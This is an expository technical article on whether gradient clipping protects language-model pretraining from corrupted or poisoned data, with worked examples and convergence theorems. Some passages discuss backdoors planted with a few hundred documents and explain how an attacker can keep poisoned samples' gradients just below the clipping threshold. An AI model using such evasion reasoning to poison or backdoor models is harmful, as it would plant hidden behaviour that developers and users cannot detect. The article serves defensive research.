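# Gradient clipping as a defence against corrupted or poisoned batches in language-model pretraining

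## How a training batch becomes an update, and where clipping acts

Gradient clipping limits how far a single update can move a model. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving how each model parameter should change to lower the error on some data. If the gradient is longer than a chosen threshold, the program shrinks it before updating the model. *Gradient Clipping Beyond Vector Norms* (Yukhimchuk, Kolar and colleagues, 2026) describes clipping as a standard tool for stabilizing training. Language-model developers use it in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, most of it from the public web.

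Some of that text is corrupted, meaning damaged by accident (garbled or endlessly repeated, for example), and some is poisoned, meaning somebody planted or altered it to change what the model learns. Both kinds reach the model as a few sequences in a batch, the set of training sequences whose gradients the program averages to make one update. Clipping already runs at every step and adds little computation, so it would be convenient if it also limited the harm such text does.

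Gradient clipping was introduced to control exploding gradients caused by the architecture of recurrent networks, not to defend against corrupted or poisoned batches. These older networks process a sequence one element at a time with the same weights, so the gradient contains a product of one matrix per time step, which can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) describes the result as a steep wall in the error surface. An ordinary step taken at the wall moves the model far away, while a shortened step keeps it close enough for training to continue. Mikolov had already clipped gradients entry by entry in his 2012 doctoral thesis, but the joint paper rescaled the whole gradient so that the step would still lead downhill for the current batch. Errors fell on both training and test data,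 and the paper concluded that clipping "solves an optimization issue".

### One step of pretraining

A batch in a small pretraining run might hold 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about half a million tokens per update. Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026) used batches of this size in *ZEMA* to train a model of 162 million parameters over about 6,100 updates. Jiang, Semenov and Stich (2026) trained models of about 800 million parameters on batches of roughly a thousand sequences in *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping*.

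The model assigns a probability to each token of a sequence, given the tokens before it. The loss is the penalty for poor predictions. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual objective, in which the loss of a sequence is the sum of −log p(token | preceding tokens) over its tokens. A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 13.8 if the model gave it a probability of one in a million.

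Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and finds how the loss would change with each parameter. Write gᵢ for the gradient of sample i and B for the number of samples. The batch gradient is

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B.

Because differentiation is linear, "the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients" (*Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory*, 2026). Each sample in a batch of 256 therefore has the same nominal weight, about 0.4%, however long its gradient is. A sample whose gradient is 256 times as long as a typical one contributes more to the average than the other 255 samples could together, even if their gradients all pointed in the same direction.

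Next comes clipping, and after it the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into an update U. The weights W of a layer then change by

W ← (1 − ηλ) W − ηU,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the general size of steps, and λ is the weight decay, a small constant pull towards zero.

In ordinary pretraining, clipping acts only on the gradient averaged over the batch. Dadsetan and colleagues explain that the usual backward pass never stores each sample's gradient separately, because it multiplies the errors and inputs of the entire batch in one operation that sums over the samples. *R&B* (2025), which needed per-sample gradients to balance a mixture of training data, likewise notes that standard pipelines provide only batch gradients. Large runs split the batch into microbatches, each small enough for one graphics processor, but as *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization*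 (2024) describes, the program averages the microbatch gradients too before it updates the model. If the final gradient is unusually long, its length does not show whether one sequence or all of them caused it.

### The gradient of a layer as a matrix

Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs multiplies its input by a 3,072 × 768 matrix of weights. Its gradient has one entry for each weight, so it is a matrix of the same shape. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) notes that this shape does not depend on the batch size.

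For a single token, a layer's gradient matrix is a column of output errors multiplied by a row of inputs. Every row of the matrix is a multiple of that input row, so the matrix has rank one. The gradient for a sequence is the sum of these matrices over its tokens, and the batch gradient is the average over the sequences.

The singular values of a matrix measure how strong its separate directions are. In a toy example, a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and a batch has four samples. Three samples are clean, and each has a gradient with rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The fourth is corrupted and has a gradient with rows (18, 18) and (18, 18). The batch's average gradient has rows (6, 3) and (3, 6).

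Multiplying this average by the vector (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which is nine times as long. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (3, −3), which is three times as long. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and 9 and 3 are the singular values of the matrix. The larger value comes entirely from the corrupted sample and the smaller one entirely from the clean samples, because this example gives the two kinds of sample perpendicular gradients, whereas real gradients overlap.

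The spectral norm of the matrix is its largest singular value, here 9, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The Frobenius norm is the ordinary length of the matrix treated as one long list of numbers, here √(6² + 3² + 3² + 6²) = √90, or about 9.5. The squared singular values also sum to 90, since 9² + 3² = 90. A matrix has a spectral spike when one or a few of its singular values are far larger than the rest. A spike can dominate the Frobenius norm even though it occupies only a few of the hundreds of directions in a real layer.

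### Four clipping rules

Global norm clipping is the usual rule in pretraining. The program strings the gradients of all layers together into one list g, measures its length ‖g‖, and replaces g by

g · min(1, c / ‖g‖),

where c is the threshold. If the length is 4 and the threshold is 1, every number in the gradient shrinks to a quarter of its value. The direction stays the same. A corrupted sample that made the gradient four times too long thus costs the clean samples in its batch three quarters of their effect, while its own share of the update remains what it was. Pascanu and colleagues suggested setting the threshold by looking at the average norm over a large number of updates.

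Per-tensor clipping applies the same formula separately to each tensor (an array of numbers, here usually a parameter matrix), with its own threshold. It can catch a spike in one layer that barely changes the global norm. Suppose a small matrix normally has a gradient of length 0.1 while all the others together have length 0.8. If the small one jumps fivefold, the global norm rises only from 0.81 to 0.94, and a global threshold of 1 does nothing. In *AdaGC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) keep a running average γ of each tensor's past gradient lengths, measured after clipping, and scale its current gradient g by min(1, λγ / ‖g‖). They tried values of 1.03 to 1.05 for λ, which is a tolerance here rather than the weight decay above, so a clipped gradient could exceed its recent average length by only a few per cent. They use global clipping for the first hundred steps to give the average a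 sensible starting point.

Spectral clipping limits the singular values of each gradient matrix. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix G as U·diag(σ₁, σ₂, …)·Vᵀ, where U and V hold the directions (this U is unrelated to the optimizer's update) and the σ's are the strengths. Spectral clipping replaces every σ with min(σ, c) and multiplies the parts back together, which leaves the directions and any strengths below the threshold c unchanged. A gradient that is a single column has only one singular value, equal to its length, so the rule reduces to norm clipping, as Yukhimchuk and colleagues point out. A full decomposition of every large matrix at every step would be slow, so Yukhimchuk and colleagues compute only the top few singular values, while Jiang and colleagues approximate the clipping by repeated matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. The "global clipping"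 that Jiang and colleagues compare with their method scales one matrix by its own Frobenius norm, so it is a form of per-tensor clipping.

These three rules all take the averaged gradient as input. Per-example clipping comes earlier in the step. It shortens each sample's gradient on its own,

gᵢ ← gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖),

and only then does the program take the average. No sample can contribute more than C/B to the result, whatever it contains. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, used the rule to hide whether any given example was in the training data, with random noise added after the clipping. They remarked that for purposes other than privacy "it usually suffices to clip after averaging". The remark concerns ordinary training of deep networks, where the purpose is stability, and it does not settle what suffices against a hostile sample.

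The toy batch shows how much the place in the step can matter. With a threshold of 3 for the averaged gradient and of 4 for single samples (4 being the length of a clean sample's gradient), the rules give these results:

| Rule | Rows of the resulting gradient | Strength of the corrupted direction | Strength of the clean direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | (6, 3), (3, 6) | 9 | 3 |
| Norm clipping of the average | (1.90, 0.95), (0.95, 1.90) | 2.85 | 0.95 |
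| Spectral clipping of the average | (3, 0), (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Per-example clipping, then averaging | (2, −1), (−1, 2) | 1 | 3 |

The toy model has a single matrix, so global and per-tensor clipping are identical, and the second line covers both. Norm clipping leaves the corrupted direction three times as strong as the clean one, the same ratio as without clipping. Per-example clipping reverses the ratio because it cuts the corrupted gradient from length 36 to length 4 before it is combined with the others. The thresholds make spectral and per-example clipping look better than they would in real training, because each is set exactly at the level of the clean samples, which nobody running a real training job knows so precisely.

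Per-example clipping has stayed rare outside privacy work largely because it is slow to compute. Goodfellow (2015) noted in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* that most software frameworks could not return gradients for single samples. Running backpropagation once per sample roughly doubles the arithmetic and gives up the parallel processing that makes batches fast. He offered a shortcut for simple networks, in which each layer receives one input vector per sample. The length of a sample's gradient is then the length of its error vector times the length of its input vector, and backpropagation has already computed both vectors. The program can rescale the errors and repeat the last multiplication to get the clipped gradient. In a language model, a layer receives one vector per token, so a sample's gradient is a sum of products of error and input vectors, and its length no longer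 factors in this way.

Computing per-example gradients was still the slowest part of private training in 2023, according to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023). That overhead may be shrinking. Dadsetan and colleagues needed the spread of the gradients within each batch for their optimizer. A direct implementation took 1.59 times as long per step as the standard optimizer, and a reorganized one took 1.046 times as long. The 1.046 figure does not apply directly to clipping, which is more demanding because the program must compute the full length of a sample's gradient before adding that gradient to the sum.

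### What Adam keeps from earlier batches

The optimizer in most of these runs is Adam, or its variant AdamW, which applies weight decay separately as in the formula for W above. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, store two running averages for every parameter. The first, m, averages recent gradients. The second, v, averages their squares. With their default settings each new gradient g changes them as follows:

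m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

The parameter then moves by the learning rate times m/√v, apart from a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient in a run by ten would not change the steps, because m and √v would both grow tenfold. Clipping that shortened every batch's gradient by the same factor would therefore have almost no effect under Adam. Clipping can, however, change the weight of one batch relative to the batches around it.

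The two averages also prolong the effect of a bad batch. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so that m and v are both 1, and one batch produces a gradient of 100. Then m jumps to 10.9 and v to about 11, and the step is 3.3 times its normal length. The excess in m shrinks by a tenth at each step, but the excess in v decays over roughly a thousand steps. Fifty steps later, m is almost back to 1 but v is still above 10, so the parameter moves at about a third of its normal speed. After a thousand steps, its speed is still less than half of normal. If clipping had first cut the gradient from 100 to 2, the immediate step would have been about 10% longer than usual and the later ones nearly normal.

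Wang and colleagues call this contamination of the optimizer's stored averages, and they argue that the gradient must be clipped before it enters them. Some rules instead cap the update U after Adam has computed it. Jiang and colleagues apply spectral clipping at that point and optionally clip the raw gradient too. Capping the update limits how far the weights move in one step, but the bad gradient is already in m and v. Clipping beforehand keeps an oversized gradient from dominating the averages, but it cannot undo the mixing of samples, because Adam too receives only the average over the batch.

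### Three things a defender may want

Whether clipping "works" against bad samples depends on what the defender hopes to prevent, and three aims are easy to run together.

The most modest goal is that the run does not diverge. Developers watch for loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the training loss that may be brief or lasting. Wang and colleagues list noisy or ill-formed samples among the common causes, along with hardware faults, limited numerical precision and poorly chosen optimizer settings. Developers usually respond to bad data by resuming the run and skipping the offending batches. A failure to meet this goal is visible in the loss curve.

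A defender may also want to preserve the model's general quality. A run can finish smoothly and still produce a somewhat worse model, because junk data affected the weights over thousands of steps or because clipping kept shrinking useful gradients. Attackers can also try to lower a model's general quality. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning, and says that it degrades a model indiscriminately and that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it. For a language model, those measures are the loss on held-out text and benchmark scores.

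The third aim is that the model learns no planted behaviour. NIST classes planted behaviour separately, as an integrity violation that affects only a small set of chosen inputs. The main example is the backdoor, behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted working backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with as few as 250 documents. They assume an attacker who wants the model to behave normally without the trigger, in which case ordinary evaluations can miss the backdoor.

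An attack of this kind can therefore succeed while the loss curve stays smooth and benchmark scores stay good. Evidence that clipping prevents loss spikes does not by itself show whether it stops such an attack. Clipping responds to the length of a gradient or to its singular values, so it has no basis for distinguishing a poisoned sample from its neighbours if the sample's gradient is no larger than theirs.

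## What theory says when bad samples act as rare random errors

The easiest bad sample to defend against has a very long gradient that points in a random direction. Clipping shortens long gradients, and random directions cancel out over many steps, so the defence only has to limit the damage from each bad update. For errors of this kind, Jiang and colleagues and Yukhimchuk and colleagues have both proved that training with spectral clipping converges. The two groups describe the errors differently, and spectral clipping has an advantage over norm clipping only under Jiang and colleagues' description.

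### A signal with a spike added

Jiang and colleagues take the gradient of one parameter matrix and write it as

g = G + N, with N = ℓUVᵀ.

G is the signal, the gradient that remains once the noise has averaged out. N is a spectral spike of size ℓ. U and V each have r perpendicular columns of length one, so N has exactly r nonzero singular values, all equal to ℓ. The rank r is small, and ℓ is much larger than ‖G‖₂, the spectral norm of the signal.

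The columns of U and V are random and average to zero. They must also spread over many directions, and a number κ measures how concentrated they are. For a rank-one spike in d dimensions, the mean squared overlap between the spike's direction and any fixed direction must be at most κ/d. The value of κ ranges from 1 for spikes that favour no direction to d for spikes that always lie along the same line.

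Write g̃ for the clipped gradient. The theorems in this section concern stochastic gradient descent, which simply subtracts ηg̃ from the weights, without Adam's rescaling. If the loss is smooth, then

new loss ≤ old loss − η⟨G, g̃⟩ + ½Lη²‖g̃‖².

Here ⟨G, g̃⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move. The middle term is the progress along the signal, and the last term is the penalty for a long step. A good clipping rule therefore keeps ⟨G, g̃⟩ large and ‖g̃‖ small.

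Spectral clipping does both under three conditions. The spike must be large (ℓ ≥ 9√r‖G‖₂), its directions must be spread out (κ ≤ q/(25r²), where q is the smaller dimension of the matrix), and the threshold c must be at least ‖G‖₂. Jiang and colleagues prove that, on average,

⟨G, g̃⟩ ≥ ⅓‖G‖² and ‖g̃‖² ≤ rc² + ‖G‖².

Without clipping, the average squared length would be rℓ² + ‖G‖². Clipping replaces the spike's size with the threshold and keeps at least a third of the progress along the signal.

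The proof uses two standard facts about matrices. First, adding a matrix of rank r to G can lift at most r singular values above ‖G‖₂, so clipping changes only those r. Second, when the spike is this large, the top r directions of g nearly coincide with the spike's directions. The sine of the angle between them is at most ‖G‖₂/(ℓ − ‖G‖₂), which is one eighth when ℓ is nine times ‖G‖₂. Clipping therefore removes almost nothing but the spike. The remaining overlaps with the signal total at most two thirds of ‖G‖², which leaves the one third in the result.

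The condition on κ is mild for a rank-one spike and gets stricter as the rank increases. In a 3,072 × 768 matrix, a rank-one spike can be about 30 times more concentrated than a uniformly random one and still satisfy the condition. A rank-five spike must be almost perfectly uniform, and the result does not cover rank six.

For norm clipping of the same matrix, Jiang and colleagues prove a much weaker result. If ℓ is at least 3‖G‖ and the threshold is low enough for clipping to act every time (c ≤ √r(ℓ − ‖G‖₂)), then ‖g̃‖ = c and the average of ⟨G, g̃⟩ lies between 80% and 100% of

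(c / (√r ℓ)) ‖G‖².

Progress along the signal shrinks proportionally as the spike grows. A threshold above the length of the whole gradient would preserve the signal but also let the whole spike through.

For example, a signal with 16 singular values of 1 has a norm of 4. Adding a perpendicular spike of size 40 raises the norm to √(16 + 1,600), or about 40.2. Norm clipping at 4 then divides everything by about ten. The signal's norm falls to 0.4 and the spike's to just under 4, so the spike still makes up 99% of the squared norm. Spectral clipping at 1 leaves all 16 signal values unchanged and cuts the spike to 1, so the spike makes up only about 6% of the squared norm. If the spike were 4,000, norm clipping would shrink the signal to a thousandth of its size, while spectral clipping would give the same result as before.

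### When the size of the spike stops mattering

From these two results Jiang and colleagues derive limits on the length of training. Let K be the number of steps needed to bring the typical gradient length down to ε, F the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and M the largest spectral norm that the true gradient ever has. With spectral clipping at c = 10√r M,

K ≤ 36 LF/ε² + 72 r · min(10√r M, 10ℓ/9)² · LF/ε⁴.

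With norm clipping, for spikes at least three times as large as the longest true gradient and thresholds of at most ⅔√r ℓ,

K ≤ 4rℓ² · LF/ε⁴.

The first limit stops growing once ℓ exceeds 9√r M, but the second grows with ℓ² without bound, as it does for training without clipping.

Both bounds are upper limits, so they do not prove that norm clipping must be slower. The cap on how much signal norm clipping can keep is better evidence that it is. With M = 1 and a spike of rank one, the coefficient of LF/ε⁴ levels off at 7,200 for spectral clipping but is only 6,400 for norm clipping at ℓ = 40, so spectral clipping has the better guarantee only for spikes above about 42. The theorem limits the damage from enormous spikes but guarantees little about moderate ones. Its threshold is 10, ten times the one in the example. Clipping at that level would leave the spike with 86% of the squared norm,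 and any spike smaller than 9 would pass through unchanged.

The threshold c does not appear in the limit for norm clipping because of the model's least realistic assumption, that every gradient contains a spike of the same size. Norm clipping therefore shrinks every step by nearly the same factor, which a higher learning rate would undo. If only some batches are bad, norm clipping shortens the bad steps relative to the good ones, as a defender wants.

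The smoothness inequality shows how much this changes the comparison. With the best fixed learning rate, the guaranteed average fall in the loss per step is the square of the average ⟨G, g̃⟩ divided by 2L times the average of ‖g̃‖². For the signal in the example, it would be 8/L if there were no spikes. The table gives it in the same units, 1/L, for perpendicular spikes:

| Rule | Spike of 40 in every batch | Spike of 40 in 1% of batches | Spike of 4,000 in 1% of batches |
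|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.08 | 4.0 | 0.0008 |
| Norm clipping at 4 | 0.08 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Spectral clipping at 1 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

When spikes are rare, norm clipping and spectral clipping both remove nearly all of the harm, and spectral clipping's only added benefit is that it keeps the signal norm clipping loses in the bad batches. Its advantage is large only when spikes are common. Jiang and colleagues regard spikes as an ordinary feature of gradient noise and report finding them in real gradients.

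Their synthetic test follows the model closely. They trained a classifier with a single 50 × 50 weight matrix, whose true gradient had a spectral norm of at most about 15, and added a random spike of size 10, 100 or 1,000 at every step. At size 10, training went about equally well with spectral clipping, norm clipping and no clipping. At the larger sizes, norm clipping and no clipping needed much lower learning rates to avoid divergence, so they converged more slowly. Spectral clipping still converged quickly with its threshold fixed at 15. That threshold is far below the one in the theorem, so the method can perform better than the theorem guarantees.

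### Heavy-tailed noise and the bias of clipping

Yukhimchuk and colleagues assume nothing about the shape of the errors. Their batch gradient equals the true gradient on average, and the error satisfies

E‖error‖^α ≤ σ^α

for some α above 1 and at most 2. The case α = 2 is the classical assumption of finite variance. A smaller α allows heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is x^(−1.5). One batch in a thousand then has an error above 100, and one in a million has an error above 10,000. The variance is infinite, but the condition still holds for every α below 1.5.

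For K steps of spectral clipping at a fixed threshold c, with a learning rate of 1/(4L√K), they prove that the smallest expected squared gradient length along the way is at most

16LF/√K + C c^(2−α) σ^α / (8√K) + 2Δ.

C depends only on α and the smaller dimension of the matrix. The first term is the ordinary optimization error, and the second is the effect of noise after clipping. The last term, Δ, is the squared bias of clipping, averaged over the steps. The bias is the difference between the true gradient and the average clipped gradient.

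If α = 2, the factor c^(2−α) equals 1 and the threshold drops out of the noise term. Lowering the threshold then gains nothing in the bound and can add bias, so the best choice is not to clip at all. If α is below 2, the noise term becomes infinite without a threshold, and some clipping is necessary for the bound to mean anything. The case for clipping in this theorem therefore depends entirely on heavy tails. (It also concerns only errors that vary from batch to batch, and not exploding gradients, the original reason for clipping.)

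The bias can move a parameter in the wrong direction. If a parameter's gradient is −1 in nine batches out of ten and 19 in the tenth, the average is +1. Clipping at 1 turns the 19 into a 1, and the average becomes −0.8, so more training makes the parameter worse. The rare, large gradients in this example carry the information that matters, but clipping shrinks them just as it would shrink gradients from corrupted batches. Norm clipping has the same kind of bias. In a small regression problem, Yukhimchuk and colleagues found that the bias stayed above zero for constant thresholds of 0.1 or less and vanished for sufficiently large ones.

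Their second theorem controls the bias by keeping the threshold high, at no less than 8σ. In the example above σ is 6, so the threshold would be at least 48 and clipping would never act. If the threshold also grows with the length of the run, as σK^(1/(3α−2)), and the learning rate is small enough, the bound on the squared gradient length, once gradients are small, shrinks in proportion to

K^((2−2α)/(3α−2)).

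For α = 2 this is K^(−1/2), the usual rate without clipping. Halving the bound then takes four times as many steps, compared with 5.7 times as many for α = 1.5 and about 90 times as many for α = 1.1. With clipping, training provably converges under heavy-tailed noise, but the noise still slows it down.

No method can improve on this rate in general, a result that *Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2024) credits to Zhang and colleagues (2020). The 2024 paper also shows that dividing gradients by their length achieves the same rate without clipping. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves convergence under heavy-tailed noise for Muon, an optimizer that makes all singular values of its running average of gradients equal. Clipping is thus one of several ways to stop rare, huge gradients from dominating training.

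The heavy-tail theory gives no reason to prefer spectral clipping to norm clipping. The proven convergence rate is the same, and the guarantee for spectral clipping is weaker because it requires a smaller learning rate, at most 1/(4dL), where d is the smaller dimension of the matrix. For a 3,072 × 768 layer, d is 768 with spectral clipping but 1 with norm clipping, which treats the layer as one long vector. The theorem assumes only a limit on the total size of the error, so the guarantee is no better when the error occupies few directions. Jiang and colleagues find an advantage for spectral clipping because they assume that it does.

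The thresholds in such proofs are also far higher than in normal practice. Over 10,000 steps, K^(1/(3α−2)) is 10 for α = 2 and about 40 for α = 1.5, so the threshold would be 10 or 40 times σ, and higher still in a longer run. *Tight Long-Term Tail Decay of (Clipped) SGD in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026), which analyses the probability of a bad outcome late in training, comes closer to practice. When the variance is finite, its threshold grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the step number, so clipping acts more often, as it does in real runs. The user must still know α and a limit on the true gradient to set the threshold.

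### Making spectral clipping affordable

The full singular value decomposition of an m × n matrix takes on the order of mn² operations, where n is the smaller dimension. For a 3,072 × 768 layer that is about 1.8 billion per step. Yukhimchuk and colleagues compute only the ten largest singular values. A randomized algorithm first finds a small subspace that contains the dominant directions of the gradient and then decomposes the matrix within it. The program works out by how much each of the ten values exceeds the threshold and subtracts that excess from the original gradient:

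G − U · diag(σᵢ − min(σᵢ, c)) · Vᵀ.

Everything outside the ten directions stays unchanged. The number of operations falls to about mnr + (m + n)r² with r = 10, or roughly 24 million for the same layer. On an image-classification task, this shortcut performed about as well as the full decomposition. However, if a batch produces more than ten singular values above the threshold, the eleventh and later ones pass unclipped.

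Since σ is unknown in practice, Yukhimchuk and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each layer from its recent history. One version uses a running average of the layer's largest singular value, with a weight of 0.1 on the newest. The average uses values from before clipping, so a bad batch can raise the threshold for the next one. A spike 100 times the normal size would raise it elevenfold and keep it above twice its normal level for about 20 steps. Wang and colleagues avoid this in *AdaGC* by averaging the lengths after clipping. The other version uses the 85th percentile of the last 100 values. A single spike barely moves it, but bad batches would pull it up if they made up more than 15% of recent steps.

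Jiang and colleagues replace the sharp cut-off min(σ, c) with a smooth curve,

σ → σ / √(1 + σ²/c²),

which hardly changes small values and levels off at c. A value of c/10 loses 0.5%, a value equal to c loses 29%, and a value of 40c ends up just below c. In the example with 16 signal values of 1 and a spike of 40, this soft clipping at c = 1 leaves the spike with 11% of the squared norm, compared with 6% for the sharp version. The curve is useful because one matrix formula applies it to all singular values at once:

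(I + GGᵀ/c²)^(−1/2) G.

The inverse square root comes from Newton–Schulz iteration, which uses only matrix multiplication. The program divides the matrix in brackets by a number s large enough to bring all its eigenvalues to 1 or below. Calling the result A, it starts from Y = A and Z = I and repeats

T = ½(3I − ZY), Y ← YT, Z ← TZ,

until Z is close to A^(−1/2). It then divides Z by √s to undo the scaling. If A is simply the number 0.25, successive values of Z are 1, 1.38, 1.74, 1.95 and 2.00, and the correct answer is 2.

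Jiang and colleagues use ten iterations, which is enough to bring a signal value equal to c within about 1% of its correct size when the spike is 40 times the threshold. When the spike is 1,000 times the threshold, the scaling makes the signal's eigenvalues tiny, and each iteration can enlarge the corresponding part of Z by a factor of at most 1.5. The signal value then comes out at only about 6% of its original size instead of 71%. The program would need more iterations to match the theory for the most extreme spikes.

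Soft clipping of the raw gradient lengthened each training step by 15.9% for a model of 160 million parameters but only 1.4% for one of 780 million. The larger model also trained on larger batches. Clipping runs once per step regardless of batch size, while the time needed to compute the gradient grows with the number of tokens.

### The assumptions behind the proofs

The analysis by Jiang and colleagues requires the spikes to have little overlap with the signal, which is almost always true of random spikes in a large matrix. In a 3,072 × 768 layer, the overlap between a random rank-one spike and any given signal is typically about 1/1,536 of the product of their norms. For a signal of norm 4 and a spike of norm 40, the overlap is about 0.1, compared with a squared signal norm of 16.

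Spikes that keep returning to the same direction break the assumption even if they average to zero. Suppose every spike lies along the same one of the 16 signal directions, with a random sign. The strength of that direction is then 41 in half the batches and −39 in the rest. Without clipping, the average is 1, which is correct. Spectral clipping at 1 turns the two values into 1 and −1, which average to zero, so the model no longer learns anything along that direction, though it still learns along the other 15. The condition on κ excludes such cases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that spectral clipping biases the gradient, argue that the bias is often negligible when the signal has low rank, and leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

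Both papers also need the errors to average to zero. Larger batches help under the same assumption, and for heavy-tailed noise *Muon with Nesterov Momentum* (2026) proves a limit on the noise that falls steadily as the batch grows. Yukhimchuk and colleagues prove convergence for the loss whose gradient the batches estimate without bias. If the training data contains junk, that loss is the average over clean text and junk, so the theorem guarantees a model that fits both. For the guarantee to apply to the clean text alone, the gradients of the bad samples would have to differ from the clean gradient by errors that average to zero. Endlessly repeated text does not meet that condition, because every copy moves the model towards predicting more repetition.

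## What theory says about deliberate poison and batch size

An attacker who plants text in the training data also influences the direction of its gradients. The planted samples can all push the model the same way, which violates the spike model's assumption that errors average to zero. How well clipping works against them depends on how far one poisoned batch moves the model and how these movements add up over a run.

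### When clipping the average acts

Suppose that a batch of B samples contains k bad ones, each with a gradient of length m in the same direction. After averaging, they contribute a part of length km/B. Let the clean samples contribute a part of length a, at right angles to the bad one. The whole gradient then has length √(a² + (km/B)²), and norm clipping with threshold τ acts only if this length exceeds τ. If a is below τ, the condition becomes

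km/B > √(τ² − a²), or B < km / √(τ² − a²).

If one bad sample has a gradient of length 50, the clean part has length 0.3 and the threshold is 1, the square root is √(1² − 0.3²) ≈ 0.954. Since 50/0.954 ≈ 52.4, clipping acts in batches of up to 52 samples.

| Batch size | Bad part before clipping | Bad part after clipping | Clean part after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 52 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
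| 128 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 1,024 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

In the batch of 16, clipping cuts both the bad part and the clean part to about a third of their length, so the bad part stays ten times as long as the clean part. In the batch of 1,024, averaging alone reduces the bad part to a length of 0.05, and clipping does nothing. In batches of 53 to 166 samples, averaging leaves the bad part longer than the clean part but too short to trigger clipping.

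The example keeps a, the length of the clean part, fixed for simplicity. In real training, a is larger for small batches because less of the sampling noise cancels, and if a alone exceeds τ, clipping acts on every batch, poisoned or not. The assumption that the bad gradient is at right angles to the clean one matters less. Clipping would act up to a batch size of 38 if the two pointed in opposite directions, and up to 71 if they pointed the same way.

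Spectral clipping also stops acting on bad samples when the batch is large enough. If the bad part occupies a single direction of one matrix, separate from the clean directions, spectral clipping at c shortens it when km/B exceeds c. This condition does not depend on the clean part, and c can be much lower than a global threshold because it only has to exceed the largest clean singular value. With c = 0.1, spectral clipping would act on the bad sample in any batch smaller than 500, but it too would do nothing at 1,024. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that spectral clipping of the raw gradient is typically useful with small batches.

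If a fixed share p of the whole data set is bad, rather than a fixed number of samples in each batch, a large batch contains about pB bad samples, and they contribute pm to the average gradient at any batch size. A larger batch therefore dilutes a single bad document but not a poisoned data set. With m = 50, one bad sample in a thousand contributes about 0.05, too little to trigger clipping in large batches. Two in a hundred contribute about 1, which is just enough.

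Clipping helps somewhat when batches are small, because the same poison is concentrated in fewer updates. With one bad sample in a thousand and batches of 16, about 1.6% of batches contain a bad sample, and clipping cuts that sample's contribution to the update from 3.1 to 1. Averaged over all batches, the bad samples' contribution falls from 0.05 to 0.016, while the clean samples' contribution falls by only about 1%. An attacker can keep their full influence by using samples with gradient norms below about 15, which don't trigger clipping in a batch of 16.

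### Clipping each sample before averaging

Per-example clipping works at every batch size. It caps each sample's contribution at C/B, so k bad samples contribute at most kC/B to the average. With C = 1, the bad sample in the example contributes at most 0.06 in a batch of 16 and 0.001 in a batch of 1,024. The clean part keeps its length of 0.3 as long as no clean sample has a gradient longer than 1. (If the bad samples take the place of clean ones, the average can shift by up to 2kC/B, because the clean contributions disappear too.)

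Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, use the same reasoning for training on many separate computers, or workers, some of which may send false gradients. If the good gradients are no longer than ρ and a share δ of the workers is bad, clipping every gradient at ρ leaves the good ones unchanged and lets the bad ones move the average by at most δρ. Their own rule, centred clipping, limits each gradient's distance from a reference point v, by default the previous round's result:

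v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

Here xᵢ is the vector from worker i, and n is the number of workers. They prove that if at most a tenth of the workers are bad and v starts close enough to the right answer, the squared error is at most a constant times δρ², where ρ now measures the typical distance between good gradients. The constant is at least 4,000, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating how large it is.

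Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, proposed clipping each example's gradient and adding noise as a defence against poisoned data. The obstacles in pretraining are the extra computing time and memory. Clipping all the examples in a batch at once requires storing a full gradient for each. For a model with 162 million parameters, one gradient takes about 0.65 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so a batch of 256 takes 166 gigabytes. For 800 million parameters and a batch of a thousand, the total is 3.2 terabytes. Processing the examples one at a time requires storing only one gradient and a running sum, but it is slow.

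Per-example clipping also reduces the influence of rare but valid text. Suppose that 1% of the training text is in a language the model hardly knows, and that these samples have gradients of length 20 while all others stay below 1. Clipping at 1 leaves the other gradients unchanged and shrinks these to a twentieth of their length, as if the rare text made up 0.05% of the data. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Abstract Gradient Training* that private training, which combines per-example clipping with noise, risks discriminatory effects.

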